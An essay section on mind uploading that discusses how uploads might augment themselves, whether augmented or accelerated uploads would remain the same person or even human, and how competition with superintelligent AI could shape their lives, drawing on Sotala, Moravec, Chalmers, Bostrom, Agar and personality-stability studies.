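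## How uploads could be augmented and whether that would close the gap

An upload that can't earn enough to pay for its chips might try to augment itself. Augmentation here means any change, other than running faster, that gives an upload abilities its original brain lacked. Changes range from adding a calculator, which leaves the mind as it was, to training a new neural network to imitate the whole person. Small additions are fairly safe but do little to close the gap with a superintelligence, which can use the same tools. Deeper changes could narrow the gap much more, but mostly by replacing the brain's own thinking.

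Sotala sorts the advantages a digital mind could have over humans into four groups. Speed and copying are the main advantages an upload gets without any change to its mind.

| Group | Advantages | What an upload would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Speed, more memory, more trains of thought at once | Faster chips for speed, a changed mind for the rest |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new mental modules, adjustable motivation | A changed mind |
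| Co-operation | Copying, shared goals, direct communication, transfer of skills | More chips for copying, a changed mind for most of the rest |
| Freedom from human handicaps | Fewer biases, less self-serving reasoning | A changed mind |

Sotala expects these changes to be harder for uploads than for AIs, because designers can build an AI to be easy to understand and modify. This assumption was more natural in 2012 than it is now. Developers train today's AI models instead of designing them piece by piece, and can't fully explain how they work. But they can retrain a model cheaply and test it on thousands of problems overnight.

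### Tools and extra copies

An upload could use a calculator, a search engine or an AI model, as living people do. The builders could also connect such a tool directly to her brain. To multiply two large numbers, she would only have to intend to. A program would detect the intention, read the numbers from the activity of her neurons, multiply them on an ordinary processor and feed the answer back as neural activity. The hard part would be reading the numbers and writing the answer back, because the builders would have to know how her brain represents numbers, which they did not need to know to copy it.

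An external memory could hold a perfect record of everything an upload has read, but she would find only what she thought to look for, while her own memory sometimes brings up relevant facts unprompted. Tools like this carry little risk, since she can switch them off. They also do little to close the gap, because superintelligences can use them too and don't have to read the results at 250 words a minute.

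Extra copies let an upload work on several things at once, but the copies' memories drift apart. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suggest that separate streams of thought could share a memory if a program combined the synaptic changes that each one produced. In its simplest form, if the synapses had strengths w₀ when two copies parted, and w₁ and w₂ when they met again, the program would compute:

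merged strengths = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) + (w₂ − w₀)

AI developers sometimes merge neural networks in roughly this way. It can work well when both networks started from the same trained model and haven't changed much since, so it might also work for copies that separate for only an afternoon. After a year, the two copies would have altered many of the same synapses for different reasons, and adding the changes together could damage both sets of memories. Even if the merger succeeds, running two copies takes twice the chips to produce twice the experience, so each hour of work costs the same.

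### Tuning alertness, mood and attention

An upload's operators could also alter its simulated brain chemistry while leaving the connections between its neurons in place. They could imitate a drug's effects on the brain in software, without its effects on the liver or heart.

Tiredness is an obvious problem to fix. Shulman's method, which replaces a tired worker with a rested copy, loses whatever the tired one had learned. Sotala instead describes editing out the effects of boredom and fatigue, so that the upload keeps working and remembers what she has done. But sleep also helps a brain store the day's learning, so the edit would have to preserve that function. Neither method would lower the earlier cost estimates.

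Chemical changes might also improve learning. *KL1 Domain of Longevity Factor Klotho Mimics the Metabolome of Cognitive Stimulation* reports that a fragment of klotho, a protein associated with long life, improved cognition in healthy young mice. The fragment also made synapses in slices of their hippocampus, a region important for memory, strengthen more after stimulation. The samples were small, with the slices treated with the mouse version of the fragment coming from three animals and the comparison slices from five.

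A mind that can adjust its own motivation can also damage it. Sotala uses the term "wireheading" for changes that make a mind seem to be achieving its goals when it isn't. In his example, an upload who is distressed by the deaths of her friends gives herself the delusion that they are still alive. She may not want to undo the change, because she believes nothing is wrong. A copy saved the day before would help only if somebody else had the authority to restore it. Milder changes, such as removing boredom, carry some of the same risk, because boredom is unpleasant but helps people recognize when to give up on an unproductive task.

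### More neurons, and what the mouse experiments show

Extra neurons might let an upload keep more things in mind at once. Sotala points out that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. An upload's brain also wouldn't be limited in size by the birth canal or the energy available from food. But the correlation among humans is modest, and people with larger brains grew up with them. New neurons in an adult brain would have to form useful connections in a network that had already developed without them.

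Young brains can be good at adapting to new kinds of input. Sotala and Valpola describe experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that part developed visual representations. Mice normally have two types of colour-sensing pigment, but mice bred with a gene for a third learned to use the new signal and could distinguish colours that other mice can't. Adults are less flexible, though some have learned to perceive images through a grid of electrodes on the tongue. An upload's builders could perhaps make its new brain areas as adaptable as a child's, but only if they had the update rules right.

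The experiment that comes closest to augmenting a whole brain used glia, cells that support neurons and influence their synapses. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues at the University of Rochester grafted human cells that develop into glia into the forebrains of newborn mice. The review *Human astrocytes* reports that the grafted cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus and kept their human features. Human astrocytes, one type of glia, are larger and more complex than those of mice and, according to *Future think*, work about three times as fast. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that, as adults, the mice had stronger synaptic transmission and learned better. Mice given grafts of mouse glia did not improve.

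In a later experiment, reported in *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, human glia survived in mouse brains for at least 18 months, but most became a different type of cell from the astrocytes in the 2013 experiment. The improvement in memory was associated with the human cells' mutation in a gene linked to inherited Alzheimer's disease, and was clearest in males. The researchers call the method very complex and advise caution in interpreting the results.

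Another group gave mice ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans. According to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, these mice had a larger neocortex, more neurons in its upper layers, and improved cognitive abilities.

Together these experiments are good evidence that a single change can improve a mammal's brain without seriously damaging it. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could do the same for a human upload. The researchers took cells and a gene from a more intelligent species, where they had already evolved to work, and humans have no more intelligent species to take them from. The researchers also made the changes before or soon after birth, so the rest of the brain could develop around them. And a mouse that learns a maze faster is still very far from having human abilities.

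### Why brains are hard to improve

In *Algernon's Law*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple mutation made people much more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Many enhancements could still work for uploads, because natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children, whether or not they improve thinking. An enhancement that required too much food or made childbirth more dangerous would have failed in our ancestors, but it could still work for an upload, which doesn't eat or give birth.

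A later argument by Yudkowsky applies better to uploads. He argues that every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one part changes the conditions for all the rest. A second improvement then has to work in a brain that already differs from the one evolution tested. His example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people extremely sociable but poor at tasks involving shapes. On the explanation he favours, the back of the cortex is too small while the front is roughly normal, so signals from the front override other signals too often. If that is right, enlarging a useful area could by itself unbalance a mind. But the explanation is disputed, and practice may account for some of the verbal skill of people with the syndrome.

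Brains can also tolerate a lot of damage. People recover from strokes, and some have lived ordinary lives after slowly losing much of their brain tissue. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere is a good bet, since evolution had obvious reasons to limit their number. That is reasonable for modest changes. People already differ greatly in memory and intelligence, so there are probably workable brains a little beyond the best that have existed, but this doesn't show that a brain a hundred times larger would work.

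The builders would also have no documentation. A programmer who wants to change part of a program can read its comments or ask whoever wrote it, but a brain scan shows only where the synapses are, not what they are for. The same synapse may also contribute to many memories and skills.

The builders could instead use trial and error. Sotala describes how an upload could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, try a different change on each, keep the changes that work and delete the failed copies. On the earlier figures, testing 1,000 copies for one subjective month at 5x speed would cost about $5.8 billion and occupy half the world's AI chips for six days.

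If uploads are conscious, this is experimentation on people. The original can agree to the plan, but the copy is the one who wakes up confused or terrified, and who dies if the builders delete her. Shulman observed that uploads who regard deletion as no worse than brief amnesia might readily agree. Those uploads could improve faster than the rest, so competition would favour people who don't mind being deleted.

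Testing would also miss some faults, because a change might take years to cause a delusion or a slow shift in someone's goals. Suppose one change in ten has a hidden fault and testing catches 90% of these faults. About 1.1% of the changes that pass would be faulty, so an upload who accepted 100 of them would have a 67% chance of carrying at least one fault, even if the changes never interfered with each other.

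### Replacing parts of the mind

Moravec thinks economic pressure would push uploads beyond additions and into replacing parts of themselves. He describes the process in three steps.

1. The upload drops the simulated body, along with the areas of the brain that interpret the senses. Simpler programs take their place and produce roughly the same effect in consciousness.
2. She still perceives places, colours, smells and faces, but the programs represent only the details she would notice.
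3. She is still at a disadvantage to the AIs, so she buys programs from them to replace her inner thought processes, one after another, until nothing in her thinking depends on having had a body.

The first step could save a lot of computation. About a quarter of the human cortex deals mainly with vision, and the cerebellum might seem unnecessary without a body to coordinate. In the Japanese simulation described earlier, the cerebellum had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses. If those numbers are about right, removing it would eliminate nearly 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 3% of its synapses. Synapses take up most of an upload's memory, so she would need almost as many chips as before. But at 5x, updating neurons takes more than half of each step of the simulation, so she might run at about 9x without a cerebellum.

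Replacing these areas is risky because they do more than handle signals from the body. The cerebellum contributes to thinking, and people use visual areas to imagine things as well as to see them. An engineer who imagines rotating a gear would need the replacement program to support that too. The second step has a similar problem. People often fail to notice things, even unusual ones. In a well-known experiment that Sotala and Valpola mention, many viewers concentrating on a basketball failed to see a man in a gorilla suit walk through the game. But details that people don't notice can still affect what they think, and a program would have to predict what would catch someone's attention before leaving anything out.

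The third step offers the largest gains. Sotala argues that specialised modules are far more efficient than general ones, and that a better module for designing modules would speed up all later improvements. Digital minds could also share skills. For example, one upload might spend years mastering tax law and then sell that skill to others as a module.

A bought module has to exchange signals with the rest of the brain. A module that sends the same signals as the part it replaced may need less computation, but it won't make the upload think any better. If it sends better signals, the neighbouring areas must first learn to interpret them. Sotala and Valpola expect brain tissue and an artificial extension to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn to work together. Each replacement would therefore be something like a brain injury that the upload had to recover from, and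 the AIs might already be selling a newer module by the time it did.

### Joining several minds

Sotala and Valpola also consider joining two or more brains into a "coalesced mind". They base the idea on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it to treat epilepsy, each half can seem to have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola reason that connecting two separate brains might combine their knowledge and attention. Living brains would probably need at least millions of connections, and the implants Sotala and Valpola cite had about 100. Two uploads on the same computer would not need implants, because the program could connect neurons in different brains the same way it connects neurons within one.

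They base their account of how the minds would combine on a theory of attention called biased competition. An area of the cortex often has several possible interpretations of its input, and it settles on the one that other areas support most. This leads the whole cortex to concentrate on the same thing. Two connected brains that learned to support each other's interpretations should likewise share one focus of attention.

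If an economist's mind were joined to a physicist's, they might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Two minds with the same aim could also verify that they share it, which would make it easier for them to trust each other. But if the joined minds end up with only one focus of attention, they use two sets of chips to think about one thing at a time. Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that would let several streams of thought share a memory without interfering with each other.

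Split-brain surgery cuts a connection that the two halves of a brain developed with, so it is poor evidence about what would happen if two separate minds were connected. Neuroscientists also still disagree about whether split-brain patients have two minds. The practical problems of merging are easier to predict. The minds could discover that they disagree more than they thought. For example, two communists might find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Either mind could learn secrets that the other had promised to keep. An enemy could also build a faulty mind and persuade a group to absorb it.

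Competition might spread merging anyway. Sotala and Valpola point out that if the best worker in a field is 0.1% more effective than the second best, and lets employers copy her without limit, every employer might choose her. If merging gave uploads even a small advantage, those who didn't care about remaining separate could soon make up most of the population.

### Training a network to imitate the upload

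The deepest change is the distillation described earlier, which replaces the entire emulation with a much smaller neural network trained on records of the running upload. How well it works depends on what the developers record. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 125 bits of text a second, while her 86 billion neurons produce 86 billion signals a second if each fires once a second. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, developers could train a small network on the signals entering and leaving each one, and connect the networks. If it doesn't, they may have to rely mainly on her behaviour, which has the same weakness as building an upload from letters and recordings. The network might imitate her conversation very well but lose a childhood memory that never came up.

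A compact network would be easier to augment, because developers could train it further with the methods they already use on AI models. They could quickly teach it mathematics, for example, then test whether it had kept the person's sense of humor. But training can also weaken abilities that nobody thinks to test, and each further round would use methods and data chosen to improve performance rather than to preserve the person.

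### How much a small human part slows the whole

Suppose an upload replaces most of her mind but keeps some of her thinking in its original form. The earlier formula for projects held up by waiting applies here too. It is a form of Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites for computer programs. If a share h of her thinking stays in human form and the rest runs s times as fast, her total gain is:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

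Nobody has measured h for any mind, so the figures below are only illustrative. They are based on new parts that run 1,000 times as fast as the old ones.

| Share still in human form | Total gain | Speed compared with an AI made entirely of the fast parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10x | 1% |
| 1% | 91x | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500x | 50% |

Even an upload who has replaced 99% of her thinking runs at less than a tenth of the AI's speed, because the fast parts spend most of their time waiting for the remaining 1%. Faster modules hardly help, since raising s to 1,000,000 increases her speedup only from 91x to 100x.

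She could avoid much of the waiting by taking on bigger projects. Sotala mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people often use extra processors to solve larger problems, not to solve the same problem sooner. Suppose her human part spends six minutes of every hour making the important decisions, and the fast parts spend the other 54 minutes carrying them out. Together they do about 900 hours' worth of thinking in that hour. She could keep up this way in some kinds of work, much as the head of a large company gets a lot done without doing most of it. But her human part does only about one nine-thousandth of the thinking, and she has to trust nearly all the rest without checking it.

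Cost has the same effect. If the number of chips scales with the share of the emulation she keeps, keeping 1% takes 200 of the original 20,000 chips, enough to run 12 to 25 AI instances. To run on the same number of chips as one instance, she could keep only 0.04–0.08%, which would leave no chips for the new modules. If each AI instance needed 100 chips, she could keep up to 0.5%.

Chalmers hopes that people can become AI's peers by uploading and then improving the upload. He also sees an advantage in starting from humans, since the resulting minds would probably keep broadly human values.

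The 2026 forum memo expresses doubt that an upload is a better starting point than a synthetic AI. Small chemical changes can already alter someone's personality, and making a person much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. Its effects would probably also be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose design the developers control. Augmented uploads could keep pace only if everyone stopped improving AI while work on uploads continued, which the memo describes as unlikely without a worldwide moratorium.

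He is probably right that augmented uploads won't win a race against AI. Every technique that improves an upload is also available to AI developers, who don't have to preserve anyone. But Chalmers's hope doesn't require uploads to win that race. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI could work out how all of someone's neurons depend on one another, foresee the effects of each change, and adjust the surrounding parts at the same time. With that kind of help, an upload might eventually catch up if the AI was willing to devote chips to her and its own progress slowed near some physical limit.

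## Whether an accelerated and augmented upload would still be human

In Moravec's account, an upload who keeps buying better programs ends up with nothing of the mind she started with. He thinks the result might be wonderful but "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Its affairs would be as remote from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria. Chalmers thinks a person could survive changes just as large. The two views are compatible because Moravec describes the kind of mind that results, while Chalmers asks whether the person survives.

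### Four tests

"Still human" can mean at least four things. After all the changes, the upload might be:

- the same person, so that she was right to look forward to the upload's future as her own
- a mind of the human kind, which perceives, feels, remembers and pays attention in roughly the way human brains do
- a mind with human values, which cares about such things as friendship, fairness and play
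- recognisable to people who knew her, who would still take it to be her after a long conversation

A mind can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Case | Same person | Human kind | Human values | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin, molecule for molecule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult, met by someone who last saw her as a baby | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Victim in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* | Yes, if memory is enough | Doubtful | No | Not to everyone |
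| Small network trained only to imitate her conversation | Probably not | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the film as an example in his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*. In the film, aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep all their personal memories, and in that sense their psychological identity, but have the aliens' values. One woman insists that her uncle isn't her uncle, although he remembers everything he should.

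Her reaction fits the findings of *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), in which Strohminger and Nichols asked relatives of patients with three brain diseases how far each patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and kindness mattered most, and memory loss had no measurable effect. An upload's friends might therefore find it much easier to forgive her for forgetting their holidays than for becoming cold. But the relatives were judging people who were declining and still had familiar faces. Nobody has run a similar study on people who became vastly more capable.

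Philosophers usually separate numerical identity (whether someone is still the same individual) from narrative identity (what that individual is like). According to *Enhancement and Identity*, people separate the two less sharply in practice, and what someone is like even affects whether others see them as human. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on whether others recognize an upload. Friends might reject an upload who is still the same person because they dislike what she has become, or accept an imitation because they find it charming.

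### Surviving one's own improvement

If copying a person's brain preserves her, the remaining question is whether she also survives later changes to the upload. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that she survives even a change to a wholly different cognitive architecture, provided that components are replaced one at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. His claim concerns only the same-person test. A mind with such an architecture would almost certainly fail the human-kind test.

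Bostrom (2008) makes the stronger claim, in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, that the change could be good for her. He calls a being posthuman if its capacity for staying healthy, thinking, or feeling is far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. One such capacity is enough, so an upload that never aged would probably qualify even if it were no smarter than before. He adds that a posthuman might still count as human, depending on how broadly we use the word.

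Bostrom separates the claim that a posthuman life would be good from the claim that it would be good for us to become posthuman. Joe Bloggs might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. But if Bloggs's mind changed into Haydn's, he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and might no longer exist to benefit. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman can be different, because a person could gain new abilities and keep most of what she had. He lists seven conditions under which the case for her survival is strongest. An upload who streamlines herself under the economic pressure Moravec describes would meet few of them.

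| Bostrom's condition | Moravec's upload |
|---|---|
| She gains abilities without giving up old ones | No, because she replaces old ones to save computation |
| The changes are gradual | Probably |
| She chooses each step freely and competently | Doubtful, if the alternative is running out of money |
| She can still use her old abilities from time to time | Only if she pays to keep them |
| She keeps her memories and many basic desires | Memories perhaps, desires less likely |
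| She keeps many of her relationships | Doubtful, especially if her friends run more slowly |
| The changes fit her life story and her idea of herself | Depends on her |

Bostrom doesn't require all seven. He argues that we shouldn't hold technological changes to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. His best example is growing up, since an adult thinks and feels very differently from the baby she once was. If identity survives that, it should also survive enhancements that are no more profound. If we define identity so strictly that growing up destroys it, losing it in that sense can't be so bad, because nobody thinks children should stay children.

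This is a good argument for modest enhancement, but it weakens as the changes grow. Moravec's upload eventually replaces everything, which goes well beyond growing up. An adult also has many more projects and friendships to lose than a baby does. And growing up ends, whereas an upload in a competitive market might have to buy another module every few months.

Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman would be bad for some people because of their commitments. If Mr. Bloggs is devoted to his wife and she badly wants him not to become posthuman, he may be better off staying as he is, even though he would gain in other ways. Bostrom regards this as a special case, because greater abilities make most commitments easier to keep. That seems right for a commitment to finish a book, but less so for a marriage in which only one partner changes.

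### Reasons to refuse

Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that what makes an experience valuable depends partly on the species of whoever has it, and that humans therefore have a strong reason to remain human. People enjoy watching a marathon partly because they can imagine running one. A being that could run across a continent in a morning might be impressive, but human spectators couldn't imagine themselves in its place.

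Bostrom considers a similar objection, that it would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, however well rhododendrons do. He answers that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas a person can want to understand more or live longer, and so can have a real interest in changing. He also doubts that greater abilities would spoil simple pleasures, since people who learn to enjoy difficult modern music can still enjoy folk songs. These answers show that some people could benefit from becoming posthuman, but not that they would still value what they value now.

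In his 2014 book, Agar also argues that radical enhancement threatens identity by weakening autobiographical memory, our memory of our own lives. People partly rebuild their memories around their present interests, and maintain them by recalling them. An upload whose new experiences were far richer might rarely think about her old ones. Even a perfect recording of her childhood would do little to connect her to it if she never had a reason to play it.

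Writing for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher stresses that Agar claims only that radical enhancement could end a person's identity, not that it must, and that we would be wise to avoid the risk. Whether that is wise depends on the alternative. A healthy person with decades ahead of her has a lot to lose by taking the risk, but an upload who can't pay for the chips she runs on might lose everything by refusing to change, so the same caution could lead her to accept.

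In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider doubts that pattern identity, Moravec's view of what a person is, can allow for enhancement, because enhancement changes the pattern. If every detail of the pattern matters, even learning the piano would end a person. If only some details matter, defenders of the view have to say which ones, and nobody has found a principled way to do that. Schneider concludes that we should be humble about such questions and very cautious about merging with AI.

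Gradual change doesn't fully answer her. Bostrom points out that we can imagine Bloggs turning into Haydn gradually, and that it's not at all clear Bloggs would survive even then. Yet each stage could resemble the one before closely enough to satisfy Chalmers's condition. Anyone who accepts that condition as it stands seems committed to saying that Bloggs could survive as a perfect replica of Haydn. If that's wrong, survival must also depend on how the final mind relates to the first.

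### How small losses add up

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links between two stages of a life, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same desire. Continuity requires only a chain of overlapping stages, each strongly connected to the next. An old woman may remember nothing from when she was five but still be continuous with that child, because on each day of her life since then she was strongly connected to herself the day before.

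Suppose each augmentation keeps a share r of the links to the starting mind that still remain. After n steps, the share left is:

C(n) = r^n

If each step keeps 99% of the upload's links to the original person, about half remain after 69 steps, 37% after 100, and under 1% after 500. No single step looks like a serious loss, and each stage is continuous with the one before. The upload therefore meets Chalmers's condition throughout, although she ends up with almost nothing directly in common with the original person.

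The same sum came up as an objection to gradual uploading, where it was hard to say what had gone missing. Here it is easy to say, because the upload has lost memories, dropped plans and stopped loving some people.

Parfit thought both relations matter but connectedness matters more. If he is right, the question "will it be me?" may have no yes-or-no answer at step 500, and she could reasonably care much less about that distant mind than about herself at step 5. Chalmers calls this view moderate, since it holds that each connection gives us some reason to care about a later self. He leans towards a more extreme view, on which people care about their own futures but no connection gives them a special reason to. He admits he can't give up that concern himself. Even on the extreme view, someone might want the later mind to finish her projects.

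The formula assumes that every link is equally likely to go, which is probably too pessimistic. An upload could protect a core of her mind, such as her affection for her children and a few principles. If c is the share she protects, the total becomes:

C(n) = c + (1 − c)r^n

With a protected core of 20%, about 20.5% of the links remain after 500 steps. That may be enough to keep her values human, and perhaps to keep her recognisable. But her builders would have to know where the core is in the network, and she would have to keep wanting to protect it. They could lock her values in place, but then she couldn't correct a mistaken one.

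### A thousand years of memories

An upload changes through experience even without augmentation, and a higher speed-up gives her more experience in each calendar year. At 1,000x, she gains a thousand years of memories in the time her biological sister ages one year.

Suppose 99% of the links also survive a year of ordinary experience. Nobody has measured the real figure, but the example shows how much speed matters.

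| Speed-up | Calendar time until 37% of links remain | Until 1% remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100 years | 458 years |
| 5x | 20 years | 92 years |
| 1,000x | 37 days | 5.5 months |
| 1,000,000x | 53 minutes | 4 hours |

At 5x, roughly the limit on current chips, the people who knew her could watch her change over decades and change along with her. At 1,000x, a friend who went away for six months would return to find that she had lived another five centuries. Even without augmentation, she might fail the recognition test while still having a human kind of mind.

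The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable even for a biological human, because stages far apart in time would share no memories or intentions and so wouldn't belong to the same person. Bostrom replies that people can already imagine projects that would take hundreds of years, that old people often remember their youth well, and that better memory would solve the rest of the problem. He adds that Glannon's reasoning would imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, because adults don't remember being small and small children don't plan decades ahead.

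Bostrom's reply is convincing for a life of 200 years. Over thousands of years, remembering more helps only if she still cares about what she remembers, as Agar argued. If she remembers her twenties the way she remembers a novel she once read, the link is still there but may not matter much to her.

We also don't know whether an unaltered human mind could work for that long. Nobody has lived past 122, so we have no evidence of how a brain's update rules behave after 300 years of learning. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects uploads' minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after perhaps a century or two of subjective time they retire because they can't compete with younger ones. If so, an upload running at 1,000x would have a working life of about five to ten weeks of calendar time. To stay flexible for longer, she would need the kind of redesign that might make her fail the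 human-kind test.

She could avoid much of the drift by running slowly, pausing, or going back to a saved copy of herself every few subjective years. But going back erases everything since the save, so doing it repeatedly would erase most of her life.

### What ordinary lives can tell us

The longest studies of personality show how much people change without any technology. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris and colleagues followed up 174 people from a group of 1,208 Scottish schoolchildren. Teachers had rated the children around 1950 on six traits, including self-confidence, perseverance and conscientiousness. The researchers traced as many of them as they could in 2012. The 174 who took part rated themselves on the same traits at 77, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

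Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six traits over those 63 years. A more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between the raters, found that steadiness of mood persisted to some extent. The study is weak evidence for the claim, made in newspapers, that people become somebody else by old age. Teachers did the first ratings, and the participants and their friends or relatives did the second, so some of the apparent change comes from the change of raters. Most of the original children didn't take part in the second round, and personality is still developing quickly at 14.

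In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (2019), by Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 1,795 Americans rated their own personalities as teenagers and again 50 years later, so the judge was the same both times. Their personalities changed a lot but showed some continuity. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.23, or 0.31 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. On average, traits shifted by half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity.

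We can also use these figures to test the assumption that losses multiply. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, combined 152 studies and found that the correlation between trait measurements taken about seven years apart rises from 0.54 in the college years to 0.74 after age 50. If seven such periods averaged 0.65 and the losses multiplied, the correlation after about half a century would be 0.65^7, or 0.05. Damian's uncorrected figure is more than four times as high. Part of the gap is because measurement error lowers every short-term correlation but doesn't build up over time. The rest suggests that personality has a fairly stable core, which supports the formula with a protected share c over the simpler one.

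Extrapolating to uploads is still risky. An upload running at 1,000x would live through the 63 years of the Scottish study in 23 days, and psychologists have never observed how a person changes over the thousand years after that. Some of the things that change people, such as ageing and children leaving home, might not affect her. She might also be changed by experiences no one has ever had, such as meeting thousands of copies of herself.

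The studies also measure something narrower than the four tests. A correlation between people's trait scores decades apart shows whether the shy people in a group are still the shy ones, but not whether they are the same people. Every participant at 77 also still had a human mind and broadly human values. Their traits changed, but their brains, bodies and societies kept them within the human range. Running faster doesn't by itself change the brain's design, so an accelerated upload might change a great deal and still stay within that range. Augmentation can change the design, so an augmented upload could leave the range.

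### Whether competition would leave anything human

Hanson expects uploads to stay within the human range for as long as the economy he describes lasts. Their builders copy them from humans without understanding how brains work, so the builders can make only small adjustments. In his book, uploads still fall in love, gossip and worry about status. He disagrees with Moravec mainly about engineering, since he doubts that anyone could soon replace the parts of a mind that Moravec expects uploads to sell off.

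His argument is strong for the first uploads because, as the previous section explained, human minds are hard to augment. But it applies only while redesign remains difficult, and by the time redesign becomes easy, an upload may already have lost her job to synthetic AI. Selection could also change the population of uploads without anyone altering a mind. If employers copy only people who love work and dislike holidays, every upload may pass the same-person test while the population values very little besides work.

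Bostrom takes that idea to its limit in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which challenges the comfortable belief that evolution leads to things we would value and describes two ways it might not.

In one scenario, competition removes play and leisure. Humans may have evolved humour, dance, art and other displays that take time and effort partly because they show qualities that are hard to see, such as health or intelligence. Uploads could show their qualities with less effort, for instance by letting a customer inspect their records or test a copy. Uploads that stopped dancing could then put more resources into copying themselves, and would become more common.

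How fast this happens depends on the economy. Suppose two groups start out the same size. The first reinvests all its income, and the second spends a tenth on leisure and so grows nine-tenths as fast. After the first group has doubled ten times, the second is still a third of the population. After a hundred doublings it is about 0.1%, though it would be far larger than when it started if resources allowed that much growth. Bostrom similarly distinguishes dying out from becoming a smaller part of a growing whole. Selection is much faster if wages only just cover the rent on an upload's chips, because an upload without savings who spends a tenth of her income on leisure can't pay the rent and disappears at once.

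In Bostrom's other scenario, competition removes consciousness. Uploads buy standard modules for more and more of their thinking, until the work passes between specialised modules and no complete mind is involved. If consciousness depends on how a whole mind fits together, a rich and inventive economy might contain nobody who experiences anything. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons doesn't rule this out, because it covers only parts that do exactly what the old ones did, and these modules would do something different. An upload who replaced all her thinking with modules would fail all four tests, and her output might not show when it happened.

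His later, more hopeful paper is consistent with this. In it he assumes a society that suits posthumans about as well as ours suits humans, and says he is not predicting that such a society will come about. So becoming posthuman could be very good in the right surroundings, but unrestrained competition might produce the wrong ones.

As a remedy, Bostrom proposes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The singleton would change the incentives, perhaps by taxing minds that have given up everything except work, subsidising those that keep friendship and play, or forbidding some designs altogether. One country couldn't do this alone, because these policies would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

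People who doubt the scenarios can argue that competition would preserve play and consciousness, though nobody has shown that either argument is true. Children learn through play, and scientists often have good ideas when they aren't working, so an upload without curiosity and fun might be less inventive. But even if play helps human brains, it may not help a mind built differently. Consciousness may also be inseparable from flexible intelligence, in which case uploads would have to keep it to compete.

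The remedy, a singleton strong enough to control how every mind develops, could become a tyranny with no rival to escape to. It would have to decide which ways of living deserve protection, and a mistake could last for millions of years. It would also need to act before unrestrained competitors became too powerful to control. Its rules would have to cover synthetic AIs as well as uploads. If only uploads were required to take time off work, the rule would help preserve their human values but make them even more expensive to employ.

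## How uploads could live among superintelligences without competing

Chalmers describes four options for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration because it would make humans the machines' peers. Extinction is obviously worse. He compares isolation to a country that cuts itself off and misses progress elsewhere. Inferiority means living among superintelligences as lesser beings. He doubts this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but he would still much rather be a peer.

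Integration may not be possible, however, because an upload that augments itself enough to keep up with superintelligences may retain little of the original person. An upload that does not augment itself would have to settle for isolation or inferiority, so it matters whether Chalmers dismisses those two options too quickly.

He called isolation "separatism" in a conference talk covered by The New Atlantis. It could mean that the machines live in their own artificial world, that humans live in theirs, or both. If the machines withdraw and leave the physical world alone, humans keep the Earth. If humans withdraw, the machines keep the physical world, including the computers that run the humans, so an upload could avoid all contact with superintelligences and still depend on them completely.

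Some of Chalmers's objections are weaker than they look. People in an artificial world could still read the news and learn about discoveries made outside. A fast mind could run a slow copy of itself to talk to them. People already find their lives significant even though others do nearly everything better than they do. Millions still play chess, decades after computers first beat the world champion. The objection about dependence is harder to answer, because the dependence remains even if everyone inside is content.

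### A universe for each person

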